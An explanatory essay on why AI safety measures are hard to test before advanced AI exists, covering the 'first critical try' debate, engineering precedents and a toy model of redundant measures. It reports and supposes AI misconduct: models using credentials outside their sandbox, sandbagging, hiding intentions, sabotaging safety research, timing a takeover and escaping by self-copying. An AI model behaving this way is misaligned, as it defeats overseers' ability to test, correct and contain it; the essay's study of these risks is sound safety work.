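# Testing Safety Measures for Advanced AI Before the Systems Exist

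## What it means to test a safety measure before the system exists

Research on the safety of advanced AI tries to find out which precautions would keep a very capable AI from doing serious harm. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists yet, so researchers study weaker ones, run simulations and work from theory. Lawmakers who want to require precautions have to choose them based on that evidence. Engineers in most other fields have been able to work with the machine itself and with records of how it failed.

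### How engineers usually learn

Engineers build a machine, watch it fail, find out why, change the design and build again. Henry Petroski, a professor of engineering and history at Duke University, wrote several books about this loop. *Fail-Succeed Paradox Plays a Role in Engineers' Design* (1986), a Los Angeles Times review of one of them, explains that when a bridge, an airplane or a toaster fails, people investigate what broke and why, and can then redesign the weak part or improve how they make and maintain it.

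The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how the first pressurised jet airliner crashed again after its manufacturer tried to fix it. The Comet entered service in May 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta a year later, and another fell into the sea off Elba in January 1954. The airline then stopped flying its Comets while the manufacturer modified everything that anyone could imagine as the cause, from the control surfaces to the turbine blades. Nobody suspected metal fatigue in the fuselage, so the modifications didn't address it. Flights resumed on March 23, and on April 8 a third Comet broke up near Naples. The three crashes killed 99 people.

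Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to simulate the pressure of successive flights. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would do limited damage, and they could repair the fuselage and continue. The fuselage had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights, it gave way at the corner of a squarish window. The investigators used a scale model to work out where the matching piece of the Elba wreck should lie, and searchers recovered it within hours.

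De Havilland had run its own fatigue test, in which a prototype fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles against a planned life of 10,000. But the company had earlier pressurised the same fuselage to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, and this overload made the metal around the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been overloaded this way. The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. A 1956 revision of the British rules required manufacturers to do fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

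The loop depends on failures that people can see, survive, and repeat under similar conditions. In a lecture that Northwestern University (2012) wrote up, Petroski imagined what would have happened without a visible failure if the *Titanic* had missed its iceberg. Every safe crossing would have made the builders more confident, and competitors would have copied the faulty bulkheads into bigger, faster ships with fewer lifeboats. De Havilland's own fatigue test shows the problem with relying on conditions that only look similar.

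For AI, the most important condition for learning from a failure is surviving it. The Comet crashes killed everyone on board, but the investigators, the manufacturer and the airlines were still there to learn from them. According to a summary by Contemporary Thinkers, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that learning from error usually protects people better than trying to anticipate harm, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms in advance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) puts AI among the exceptions, because nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might be civilisation-scale. The main worry is the "first critical try", the first occasion on which a failure would be irrecoverable.

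### The terms, and the systems available now

An *advanced AI* is an AI system, or a group of them, able to disempower humanity if it tried. None is known to exist. An AI is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise. An AI that behaves well only because it lacks the opportunity to misbehave is not aligned. Navaie instead uses *alignment* for the technical problem of keeping a very capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values, even in the worst case.

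A *safety measure* is anything people do to a system or around it to prevent harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. The first kind tries to make the AI itself safe through training and design. The second can limit the damage from an imperfectly aligned AI, and includes monitoring, governance and tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

A *trial* is one run of a system under stated conditions, with an observed outcome of safe or unsafe. Researchers cannot run trials on an advanced AI that does not exist yet, so they have two substitutes. A *toy universe* is a simulated or simplified world in which an AI can fail without harming anyone outside it. A *stand-in system* is an existing, weaker AI that researchers study in place of the advanced one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used both together in its *UK AISI Alignment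 Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tested whether four existing AI models tended to sabotage safety research when working as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

The best stand-ins are now very capable. In November 2026 the developer Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports that more than 1,000 AI agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code for a working prototype operating system in eight days. The model also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net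 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Researchers can therefore already run trials on systems that carry out long technical projects and find security holes, and can check whether those systems stay inside the environments their developers confine them to.

### Three questions about a measure

Three different questions can hide behind the claim that a safety measure works:

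- Does it work on the systems that exist now?
- Would it work on a system that nobody has built?
- Would that system need it?

Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to cut an AI off from everything outside it. A model could solve most of the tasks only by getting out. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. The results are fairly good evidence, for this kind of test, about a system that already exists.

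Testing a safety measure on a current system doesn't settle what the same changes would do in a much more capable one. A result *transfers* if it holds in conditions other than those in which researchers obtained it, and a result can fail to transfer even when the original trial was sound. For example, De Havilland's prototype fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles, but that result did not hold for the fleet.

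Whether a future system would need the measure is another question, and the answer depends on which other measures are in place and how well they work. The modifications made to the Comet after the Elba crash may each have worked against their intended hazards, such as engine fire or a broken turbine blade. Another Comet still broke up near Naples because none of the changes dealt with fatigue at the windows. A measure can also work but be unnecessary. If training made an AI reliably aligned, cutting it off from the internet might add cost without making it safer. If the training had failed in a way nobody could detect, the same restriction might be the only thing preventing a disaster.

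People can easily mistake evidence about a current model for evidence about later ones. If a company reports that a measure reduced bad behaviour in its current model, readers may assume that it will also work in later models, and a legislator may make it compulsory for all of them. People can also dismiss a measure too early. A lie detector for AI might look pointless when tested on a system that seldom lies, but that result would be weak evidence of its value for a system that lied often and well.

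### Three ways for a system not to exist yet

The phrase "does not exist yet" covers three situations, and they allow different kinds of trial.

In the simplest case, nobody has built the system yet, so the value of a test depends on how closely its stand-ins and toy universes resemble what comes later. Developers don't claim to know how close that resemblance is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers train larger models.

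Sometimes the system exists but lacks the power or access that would make it dangerous. An AI that could do great harm with control of a company's servers may do none in a chat window. Fable and Mythos are a small-scale example. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, and anyone can use it, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for organisations it has vetted. Such decisions partly determine what a model can do in the world, and a developer can change them without retraining the model. Researchers can run as many trials as they like on a system that lacks dangerous power, but they can't test the condition that matters most, because giving it real power would create the danger they want to study.

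The remaining possibility is that the system already has the dangerous ability and nobody has noticed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's concern that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice.

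Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists the possibility that these are stronger than it believes as another limitation of its argument. The company has also become somewhat less confident in general. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. None of this suggests that an advanced AI is already running somewhere, but it does mean that the claim "no such system is known to exist" depends partly on how well people have looked.

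### Why a passed test can mislead

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) is an early and accessible account of the problem. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Crash tests give carmakers a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers try new cars on quiet roads, where a faulty steering wheel will probably be noticed. If a fault slips through, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design. He admitted that this was an oversimplification, and ordinary engineering tests can also go badly wrong, as they did with the Comet. But he gave four reasons, each with a nickname, to expect unusual trouble with AI.

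The Lance Armstrong problem is that an AI that behaves well in tests may be safe or just good at hiding misbehavior. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but investigators later established that he had been doping all along.

The King Lear problem is that an AI may behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, but behave differently once it has a chance to take control. The name refers to Shakespeare's play, in which Lear's daughters turn on him after he gives them his kingdom.

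The AI systems of 2022 could not yet do the things researchers most wanted to study, such as deceiving their supervisors. Karnofsky compared this "lab mice problem" to studying human medicine using only mice.

The first contact problem is about AI far more capable than people. Safety methods that worked on roughly human-level systems might fail on such AI without any visible sign. Nobody has experience with anything comparable, so preparing for it is like preparing to meet extraterrestrials.

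Karnofsky expected the shortage of suitable test subjects to be temporary, and it has eased a good deal. One model leaves its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, which gives researchers plenty of unwanted behaviour to work on. He worried that by the time such systems arrived, companies might copy and deploy them so fast that researchers would have little time to learn from them.

The Armstrong problem still limits what testers can conclude. Tests in the UK institute's simulated company gave some initial evidence that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was not inclined to sabotage safety research. But the institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* acknowledges that the tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or that waits for some other trigger.

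Karnofsky also used a car example to illustrate the King Lear problem, in the version of the essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guessed that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. With an AI, the equivalent of that device may be hidden in a network that nobody can read. The equivalent of the road test would be giving the AI a real opportunity to disempower humanity and seeing whether it took the opportunity.

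## The argument that the decisive trial cannot be repeated

Regulators can repeat a road test as often as they like. If an advanced AI failed the equivalent test by taking over, nobody would be in a position to run it again. This is the core of an argument that AI safety differs from ordinary engineering. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to take over the world if they try.
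2. If they tried and succeeded, people could not recover, so nobody could use the failure to do better next time.
3. All the evidence available before that point comes from AI systems that could not have taken over.
4. Being able to take over makes a difference to how AI systems behave, or to how well safety measures work on them.
5. So when it first matters, nobody will have tested any safety measure in the conditions that count.

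The conclusion is only about testing. People sometimes rely on a safety measure in new conditions and it works. Unless the difference in premise 4 is large, the argument does not show that the measures will probably fail.

### How Yudkowsky developed the argument

The best-known statement of this argument is *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the paper that practically all of the danger comes from having to get things right on the first sufficiently critical try. He thought that if people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would work out within a century which ideas worked.

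He said he would accept an AI that completed some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he wasn't asking for perfection or mathematical guarantees.

The essay also explains why training doesn't get around the problem. Developers typically train an AI by letting it act, scoring its actions and adjusting it accordingly. They can't do this with actions that would kill the people scoring them, so they have to train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous and rely on its good behaviour to carry over when it becomes more capable. Machine-learning researchers call a change from training conditions to different ones a *distributional shift*, and Yudkowsky expected this one to be drastic. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may appear only once the AI is dangerous, and others may come back after an early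 patch seemed to fix them.

One such problem is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guessed that this would appear about midway through the sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of the problems would first appear after AIs had started hiding things. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early and study them, but they would need to foresee all of the dangerous ones, produce them, and find solutions that still worked on the real versions.

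Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call the two sets of conditions "Before" and "After" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Before is when an AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone, and After is when an AI or a group of AIs could do it if they preferred to. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, illustrates the difference with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the position. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up or deny him the real job. He also couldn't order the army to intimidate parliament, so you wouldn't learn whether he would do that once he could.

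A tester could try to fool an AI into thinking that it had such an option. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would adequately reproduce the real situation. The trick works only on an AI dumb enough to fall for it, and being told that you have a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. A good theory of how the AI thinks might predict which fake situations would put it in the same state of mind as a real one. But the test would then depend on that theory, which nobody could have tested on an AI that really had the option. They compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions in many areas but would still give wrong results for a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light. The advance warnings of this failure were small, such as a slight anomaly in the orbit of Mercury.

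By 2026, Yudkowsky thought that people working on AI safety kept misunderstanding his argument. He restated it at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), with examples from war, business and space exploration. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) In the most useful example, you can't find out whether someone will be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. They don't have to become any smarter in between, because they can already think about when it would be a good time to steal.

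The example makes premise 4 easier to believe because the AI only has to want something its developers didn't intend and be able to recognise a good opportunity. It doesn't need to have an alien mind or to change as it grows. But the premise does depend on the AI having such an unintended aim, since the two loans are much the same test for an honest borrower.

### Whether AI systems will be able to take over

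The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the first premise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs first have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that they could take over the world if they tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover whatever the AIs want, but afterward their safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, some of which look more avoidable than others.

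| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | Prospects for avoiding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs choose to work together, and are able to | Harder, because people may need some AIs to keep the others in check |
| Short-term correlated | Several AIs seek power within a short period without working together | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from communicating doesn't prevent it |
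| Long-term correlated | Several AIs seek power over a longer period without working together | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure no single AI is ever in a position to take over. But this may require relying on more AIs, such as a superintelligent one to defend against a superintelligent hacker, or another to supervise an AI whose behaviour nobody understands. Although each AI would then have less power, AIs as a group would have more, and they could take over together if they had the means to coordinate.

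Partial remedies include relying on tools that don't pursue goals of their own, technology whose properties people can verify, or defences that take fewer resources than attacks. People could also deny AIs any unmonitored way of communicating. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important line of defence with AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he expects it to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

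Cutting off communication between AIs doesn't help if they never needed to communicate. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have regained control by the second escape if it comes six months later, but they may be overwhelmed if it comes within days. A war, a natural disaster, or seeing one AI try to seize power could also give many others an incentive to try at once.

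The kinds of advantage that are harder to avoid also need more to go wrong before they cause a disaster. A single untrustworthy AI is enough in the unilateral case, while in the coordinated case a whole group has to choose to take part. This gives some reason to prefer a world with many AIs that check each other. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this is another clever scheme that people can test only with lower stakes. They are right that it wouldn't get rid of the critical try, but it might make failure less likely.

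Premise 1 is therefore plausible but not certain. Carlsmith thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably end up with a coordinated advantage. He adds that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

### Why an irrecoverable failure can still be unlikely

When Carlsmith opens a bottle of water and takes a sip, he is making a critical try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, he won't get to learn from the mistake. A scientist who runs a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano is also making one, since the experiment might conceivably set off an eruption that kills everyone. Failure is so unlikely in both cases that neither is alarming. Carlsmith concludes that an irrecoverable failure is worth worrying about only if there is also some reason to think it might happen.

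A commenter on the irretrievability essay made a similar point about its main historical example, the fall of France in 1940. France had only one try at defending itself, but Germany also had only one try at invading, and it succeeded. In a war between equal sides, each has about an even chance, even though neither can start again. Something else has to make the odds worse for AI, such as the difficulty of the problem or the differences between the tests and the real situation.

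Another commenter asked whether the phrase "one shot" means anything more than "extinction is irreversible". One reply defined a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid misses, the asteroid is no more dangerous than before, and people can launch another mission if there is time before impact. A hostile superintelligence, by contrast, could stop people from building a better one. This definition seems right, and it makes premise 2 hard to deny for a takeover that succeeds.

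There may also be more than one critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in the same discussion that each generation of AI will help to build the next, and that several of these handovers will have to go right the first time. He would guess that humanity had about a two-thirds chance of success if there were only one critical try and the only other problem was people's usual optimism about their own projects. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%.

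Kokotajlo then adds the poor understanding of how AI works, the secrecy of the companies and above all the race between them. He puts the chance of failure at around 80% or 90% if companies race ahead on their current plans. His overall estimate for catastrophe is lower, because governments might agree on good rules. These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. An argument that failure is likely needs premises such as these in addition to the claim that failure would be irrecoverable.

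If the series of critical tries never ended, the odds of avoiding failure would look very bad, because they would stay above zero only if the risk of each try shrank fast enough for the risks to add up to a finite total. But Kokotajlo expects the series to end once AIs can find an alignment method that works for all their successors.

### Learning something and learning enough

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. Until some AI is able to take over, all the evidence must come from AIs that can't. If an AI could take over and didn't, that would provide some evidence from the relevant conditions, but it would be ambiguous, because the AI might be aligned or might have failed to notice its opportunity.

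People dispute how much the earlier evidence is worth. The claim that people can learn nothing about aligning a dangerous AI from weaker ones is easy to confuse with the claim that they can't learn enough.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but said that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot. They already had simplified models of how alignment fails, and they knew they couldn't yet meet their own standards for understanding the inside of an AI.

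He also disputed the drastic shift. He wrote that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single big leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He thought researchers could study deception in advance. He granted that unsolved deception would hide later problems, but said this hardly changes the odds, since researchers lose anyway if they don't solve deception and can go on to study the other problems if they do.

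This last reply has some merit, but it assumes researchers can tell when they have solved deception. An AI that had become better at hiding its deception would produce some of the same results as one that had stopped deceiving.

Christiano wrote in his reply that humanity usually settles technical disputes through failures it cannot ignore, and that this probably won't happen in time with alignment, because companies can build valuable products without solving it. He thought the lack of this feedback made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

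In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky flatly denied holding the stronger claim. He listed the idea that humanity should "learn zero things" from earlier AIs among the misrepresentations of his view, and denied ever having said that people must get everything right from pure theory. *AGI Ruin* partly supports him, since it says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. One commenter who reread it noticed that it doesn't say whether this information would help align a dangerous AI, and that its later passages on the question are extremely negative. The commenter called Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration, which seems fair.

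Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with a story about rent. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent this month. Bob replies that she is downplaying how important it is to sell paintings, which doesn't answer her question.

In 2022 the alignment researcher Sam Marks had made a complaint much like Bob's, writing that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error. In the 2026 discussion he said he believes that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries, but that people can substantially reduce that probability by preparing with weaker AIs. They can study alignment in those systems, make the world harder to attack and get the AIs to do useful research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the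 stronger ones.

Marks concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how valuable the preparation is, and that the essay had not changed his estimate. He has a point, because the essay's examples show that good preparation can fall short, but not how far short it would fall with AI.

Researchers could learn a great deal and still not learn enough. As an invented example, suppose that 24 things change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of them, and they foresee another six and reproduce them in the laboratory. The remaining six are a surprise, and each safety measure has a one-third chance of failing because of them.

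Whether that is good enough depends on how many of the measures have to work. Suppose there are three, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and they fail independently. If all three have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. The second figure would be too optimistic for a hostile AI, because it would look for a way around all three measures at once.

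### Whether small failures will come first

Critics of the argument often say that progress will be gradual. Clara Collier, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wrote that if progress is continuous, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". One of the main aims of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, is to dispute this inference.

Bob's example illustrates the case for many shots. In real life, he'll start with the work of an intern, go on to a junior job, manage a team and perhaps become the actual mayor, rather than go straight from mock dictator of a town to dictator of a country. At each stage he'll have real power and can do real damage. Different companies will also make many Bobs, some less careful than others. For none of them to give anything away before the final promotion, they would all have to be perfect at hiding their intentions while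 still being imperfect at everything else.

On this view, an AI with a tendency to pursue its own goals will show it early. Failures might start with a leak of private data, then progress to a serious attack on a company and later to something much worse. Each failure would give people evidence about which alignment methods were still working as AI became more capable. People could still ignore the evidence or explain it away, but humanity would then have failed after many chances rather than only one.

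This expectation is reasonable for clumsy AIs but less convincing for an AI that can estimate its own chances, because gradual progress in ability can then produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the estimate reaches 90%. Its capabilities grow smoothly for 89 days and nobody sees anything wrong, then on the 90th day it tries to take over.

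The example has its own weak points. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might gamble on a 10% chance. If many AIs were making the same calculation, some would probably miscalculate and act too early. The AI in the example would also have to want a takeover so much that nothing smaller tempted it, or trust its successors to carry on its plans. Nobody knows how likely all this is, but the possibility means that continuity alone can't settle the question.

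A more ordinary worry is that a company finds bad behaviour, has no time to discover the cause and trains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This makes the model usable, but any remaining misalignment is harder to detect. The company then does the same with a more capable model. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls each time, so the company appears to be making progress.

Anthropic's sandbox tests fit both accounts. Someone who expects developers to get many attempts can say that the company saw its models reaching outside the sandbox and largely fixed this over three versions. A sceptic can point out that the last version's outputs also expressed more suspicion of being tested. The tests are good evidence that visible failures occur before catastrophic ones, but much weaker evidence that the fixes will last.

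Failed takeover attempts could also mislead people. A commenter on the irretrievability essay imagined a series of clumsy attempts that companies treat as cybersecurity problems. The companies improve their security and the public concludes that misaligned AI isn't very dangerous, while later AIs learn from the failures.

### How many small tries can make one large one

Yudkowsky argues that the claim that people will get many tries commits a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the properties of its parts. A shoe company can spoil a hundred shoes and keep trying to make a good one. But its founders usually get only one try at the company itself, because at some point the investors run out of money or the key employees lose hope.

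*Irretrievability* applies the same reasoning to France. After the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line, a hugely expensive chain of fortifications, and reorganised their army around the lessons of that war. They could lose a skirmish without losing the country. But the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. Yudkowsky therefore counts everything France tried as a single attempt. The Germans could prevent a second one without arriving instantly, as long as they moved faster than the French could rebuild their defences.

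Another commenter, citing military historians, disputed this history. The commenter said the Maginot Line was meant to make the Germans fight a decisive battle in Belgium, that it succeeded, and that France lost because its army lost that battle. This changes which part of the plan failed, but France still had no second try.

The answer about composition counters the claim that many small tries are enough to refute the argument, but it doesn't show that the large try will go badly. Someone who has made a hundred good shoes is more likely to run a successful shoe company than someone who has made none, though how much more likely depends on whether making shoes is the hard part of running the company.

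### If alignment is only as hard as the steam engine

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn up a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, has said that if developers only have to train away easily detected behavioural problems, they live in one of the easy worlds, and he doesn't expect them to fail there. But inventors had plenty of retries when they developed the steam engine, which raises the question of how hard it would have been without those retries.

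Thomas Savery patented a steam pump for drawing up water in 1698. It had problems, and later inventors improved on it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, after about four years of work. It reportedly had no brakes, and according to one story he crashed it into a wall.

Suppose you had to build the first steam vehicle in 1765 and any serious mistake would kill you. You could learn a lot about boilers and pressure by studying every pump ever made, but no pump has ever needed brakes or steering. You might think of both anyway. If you didn't, more experiments with pumps wouldn't help, although you would have learned what was missing from a single harmless crash.

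The comparison shows that a problem can be easy for people who can fail and try again but hard for people who have to succeed the first time. An alignment method might fail on a new model for a reason that its developers could fix in a week, but they might not have a week. They might also know exactly what to do and skip it because a competitor is close behind.

People might still succeed in a steam-engine world. If methods that worked on one generation of AI also worked on the next, an easy problem would probably stay easy, and little would be left to discover on the critical try. The comparison shows only that we can't conclude we will be fine just because alignment is an easy problem.

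### Which premise carries the disagreement

Yudkowsky's more careful critics mostly accept the first three premises. Carlsmith would like to make premise 1 false but doubts that people can do so for every form of the premise. Christiano and Marks agree that there will be critical tries. The critics dispute premise 4, particularly the size of the difference it describes.

An AI able to take over is in a different situation from one that isn't, but things often work in situations where nobody has tested them. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has argued that the dangerous situation might be similar to the safe ones in the respects that matter. According to a commenter in the 2026 discussion, siding with Yudkowsky means believing that a single relevant difference is probably enough to be fatal.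 Being as optimistic as Shlegeris, the commenter said, means believing either that it would take many more differences or that each one is much less likely to arise.

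## How trials show which measures are necessary, and how an unknown measure misleads

People can count the differences between a safe situation and a dangerous one only if they know which differences matter, and safety measures raise the same problem. Tamsin Leake, a writer on AI alignment, imagined three groups, each trying to convince the other two that the AI it has built is safe to switch on. Their designs are so different that they can't agree on what an AI needs to be safe. One group has a proof that its AI resists a certain kind of attack, another thinks its approach avoids the problem, and the third doesn't believe such attacks are possible. Leake had met people whose alignment proposals lacked something essential and who struggled even to understand the objection, so Leake asked how anyone could find out which requirements everybody is missing.

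Leake hoped that meeting a short list of requirements might guarantee all the rest. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, offers a precedent, since two of its requirements guarantee ten others.

Yudkowsky thinks simple solutions to alignment exist but people haven't found them. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He wrote that people who had this book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Since no one has it, people lack both those ideas and an authority to tell them which problems will kill them.

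He compared this to a change in how people build neural networks. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input, and for decades this was usually the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Training sends a correction signal back through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies the signal by its slope, which is never more than 1/4. Over ten layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size. The ReLU, which is max(x, 0), has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so the signal gets through. In the late 2000s, researchers often coped with the weak signal by training deep networks one layer at a time before training the whole network. Once they had ReLUs and enough labelled data, they could usually skip that step. An experiment in 2007 might well have shown that the step was necessary, and that would have been true of the networks people then knew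 how to build.

Yudkowsky uses the textbook as a metaphor and doesn't argue that alignment has simple solutions. The real textbook might be long and full of special cases. But the possibility that it contains a measure nobody knows about yet affects how people should interpret their trial results.

### Necessary, sufficient and redundant measures

Suppose researchers have a list of five measures, A to E. Let S be any set of these measures, and let f(S) = 1 if the system is safe with exactly those measures in place and f(S) = 0 if it isn't. Each measure is either in or out, so there are 2⁵ = 32 sets, including the empty one. For now, assume a single trial reveals f(S) without error.

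- A set S is *sufficient* if f(S) = 1.
- A measure is *necessary* if f(S) = 0 for every set S that leaves it out.
- A measure is *redundant* in a sufficient set if the set is still sufficient without it.

Whether a measure is necessary depends on the whole list, because a longer list has more sets that leave that measure out. A measure can be redundant in one set but not in another, depending on what else the set contains.

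We also assume that adding a measure never makes a safe system unsafe. Mathematicians call this property *monotonicity*. This assumption saves a lot of work, because if A, B, C and D together fail, A and B alone must fail too.

### An example with five measures

If the system is safe only with all five measures, six trials can show it. Researchers first run the system with every measure in place, and it is safe. They then run it five more times, leaving out a different measure each time, and it fails every time. (Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation.) Since removing more measures can't make the system safe again, the six trials show which of the 32 possible sets are safe, and that each of the five measures is necessary.

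Now suppose there is a sixth measure, U, which nobody has thought of and which is sufficient by itself. The results of the six trials are still accurate and repeatable, but none of the five measures is necessary, because U is enough without them. U isn't necessary either, since the original five still work. No experiment with only A to E could have revealed this. When researchers report that a measure is necessary, they can only mean that it is necessary unless there is something they haven't thought of.

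Trials can mislead even when the list of measures is complete. Suppose there are five measures. A monitor that detects dangerous actions and a switch that stops the AI in time are sufficient together, but neither is any use alone. Locks on the three exits from the AI's computing environment are also sufficient together, but useless if one exit is open. If researchers leave out the monitor or the switch, the locks still hold, and if they leave out a lock, the monitor and the switch still work. All five leave-one-out trials are therefore safe, so every measure looks redundant.

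A company that wants to save money might then drop A and C, leaving a switch that nobody knows when to press and an environment with an open exit. Six of the ten ways to drop two measures fail because they remove one from each group. The trials had shown only that the system could do without any one measure while the other four were in place.

An unrecognised measure can also be present in every trial. Suppose again that safety requires either all five measures or U, but this time U is always there. Every set passes, so all five measures look redundant until someone uses the system in conditions where U is absent. De Havilland's fatigue test went wrong in much the same way, because the earlier overload was protecting the prototype. In AI, a model's own limitations can act as U. A model too weak to carry out a long plan won't cause disasters that require one, with or without the monitor.

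Researchers can check for a hidden measure U by removing all five known measures at once. If the monitor and switch or the three locks were keeping the system safe, it will now fail. If it is still safe, either something unlisted is protecting it or it was never dangerous. Researchers can run this trial on a stand-in system, and Anthropic did something similar when it put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. With an advanced AI, a failure could be irreversible.

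### How doctors lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of the British warship *Salisbury*, chose twelve sick sailors whose symptoms were as similar as he could find. He fed them all the same basic diet and gave each of six pairs a different remedy. Five of the remedies were cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, and a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. The sixth was two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men who had eaten it was fit for duty and the other was recovering better than anyone else.

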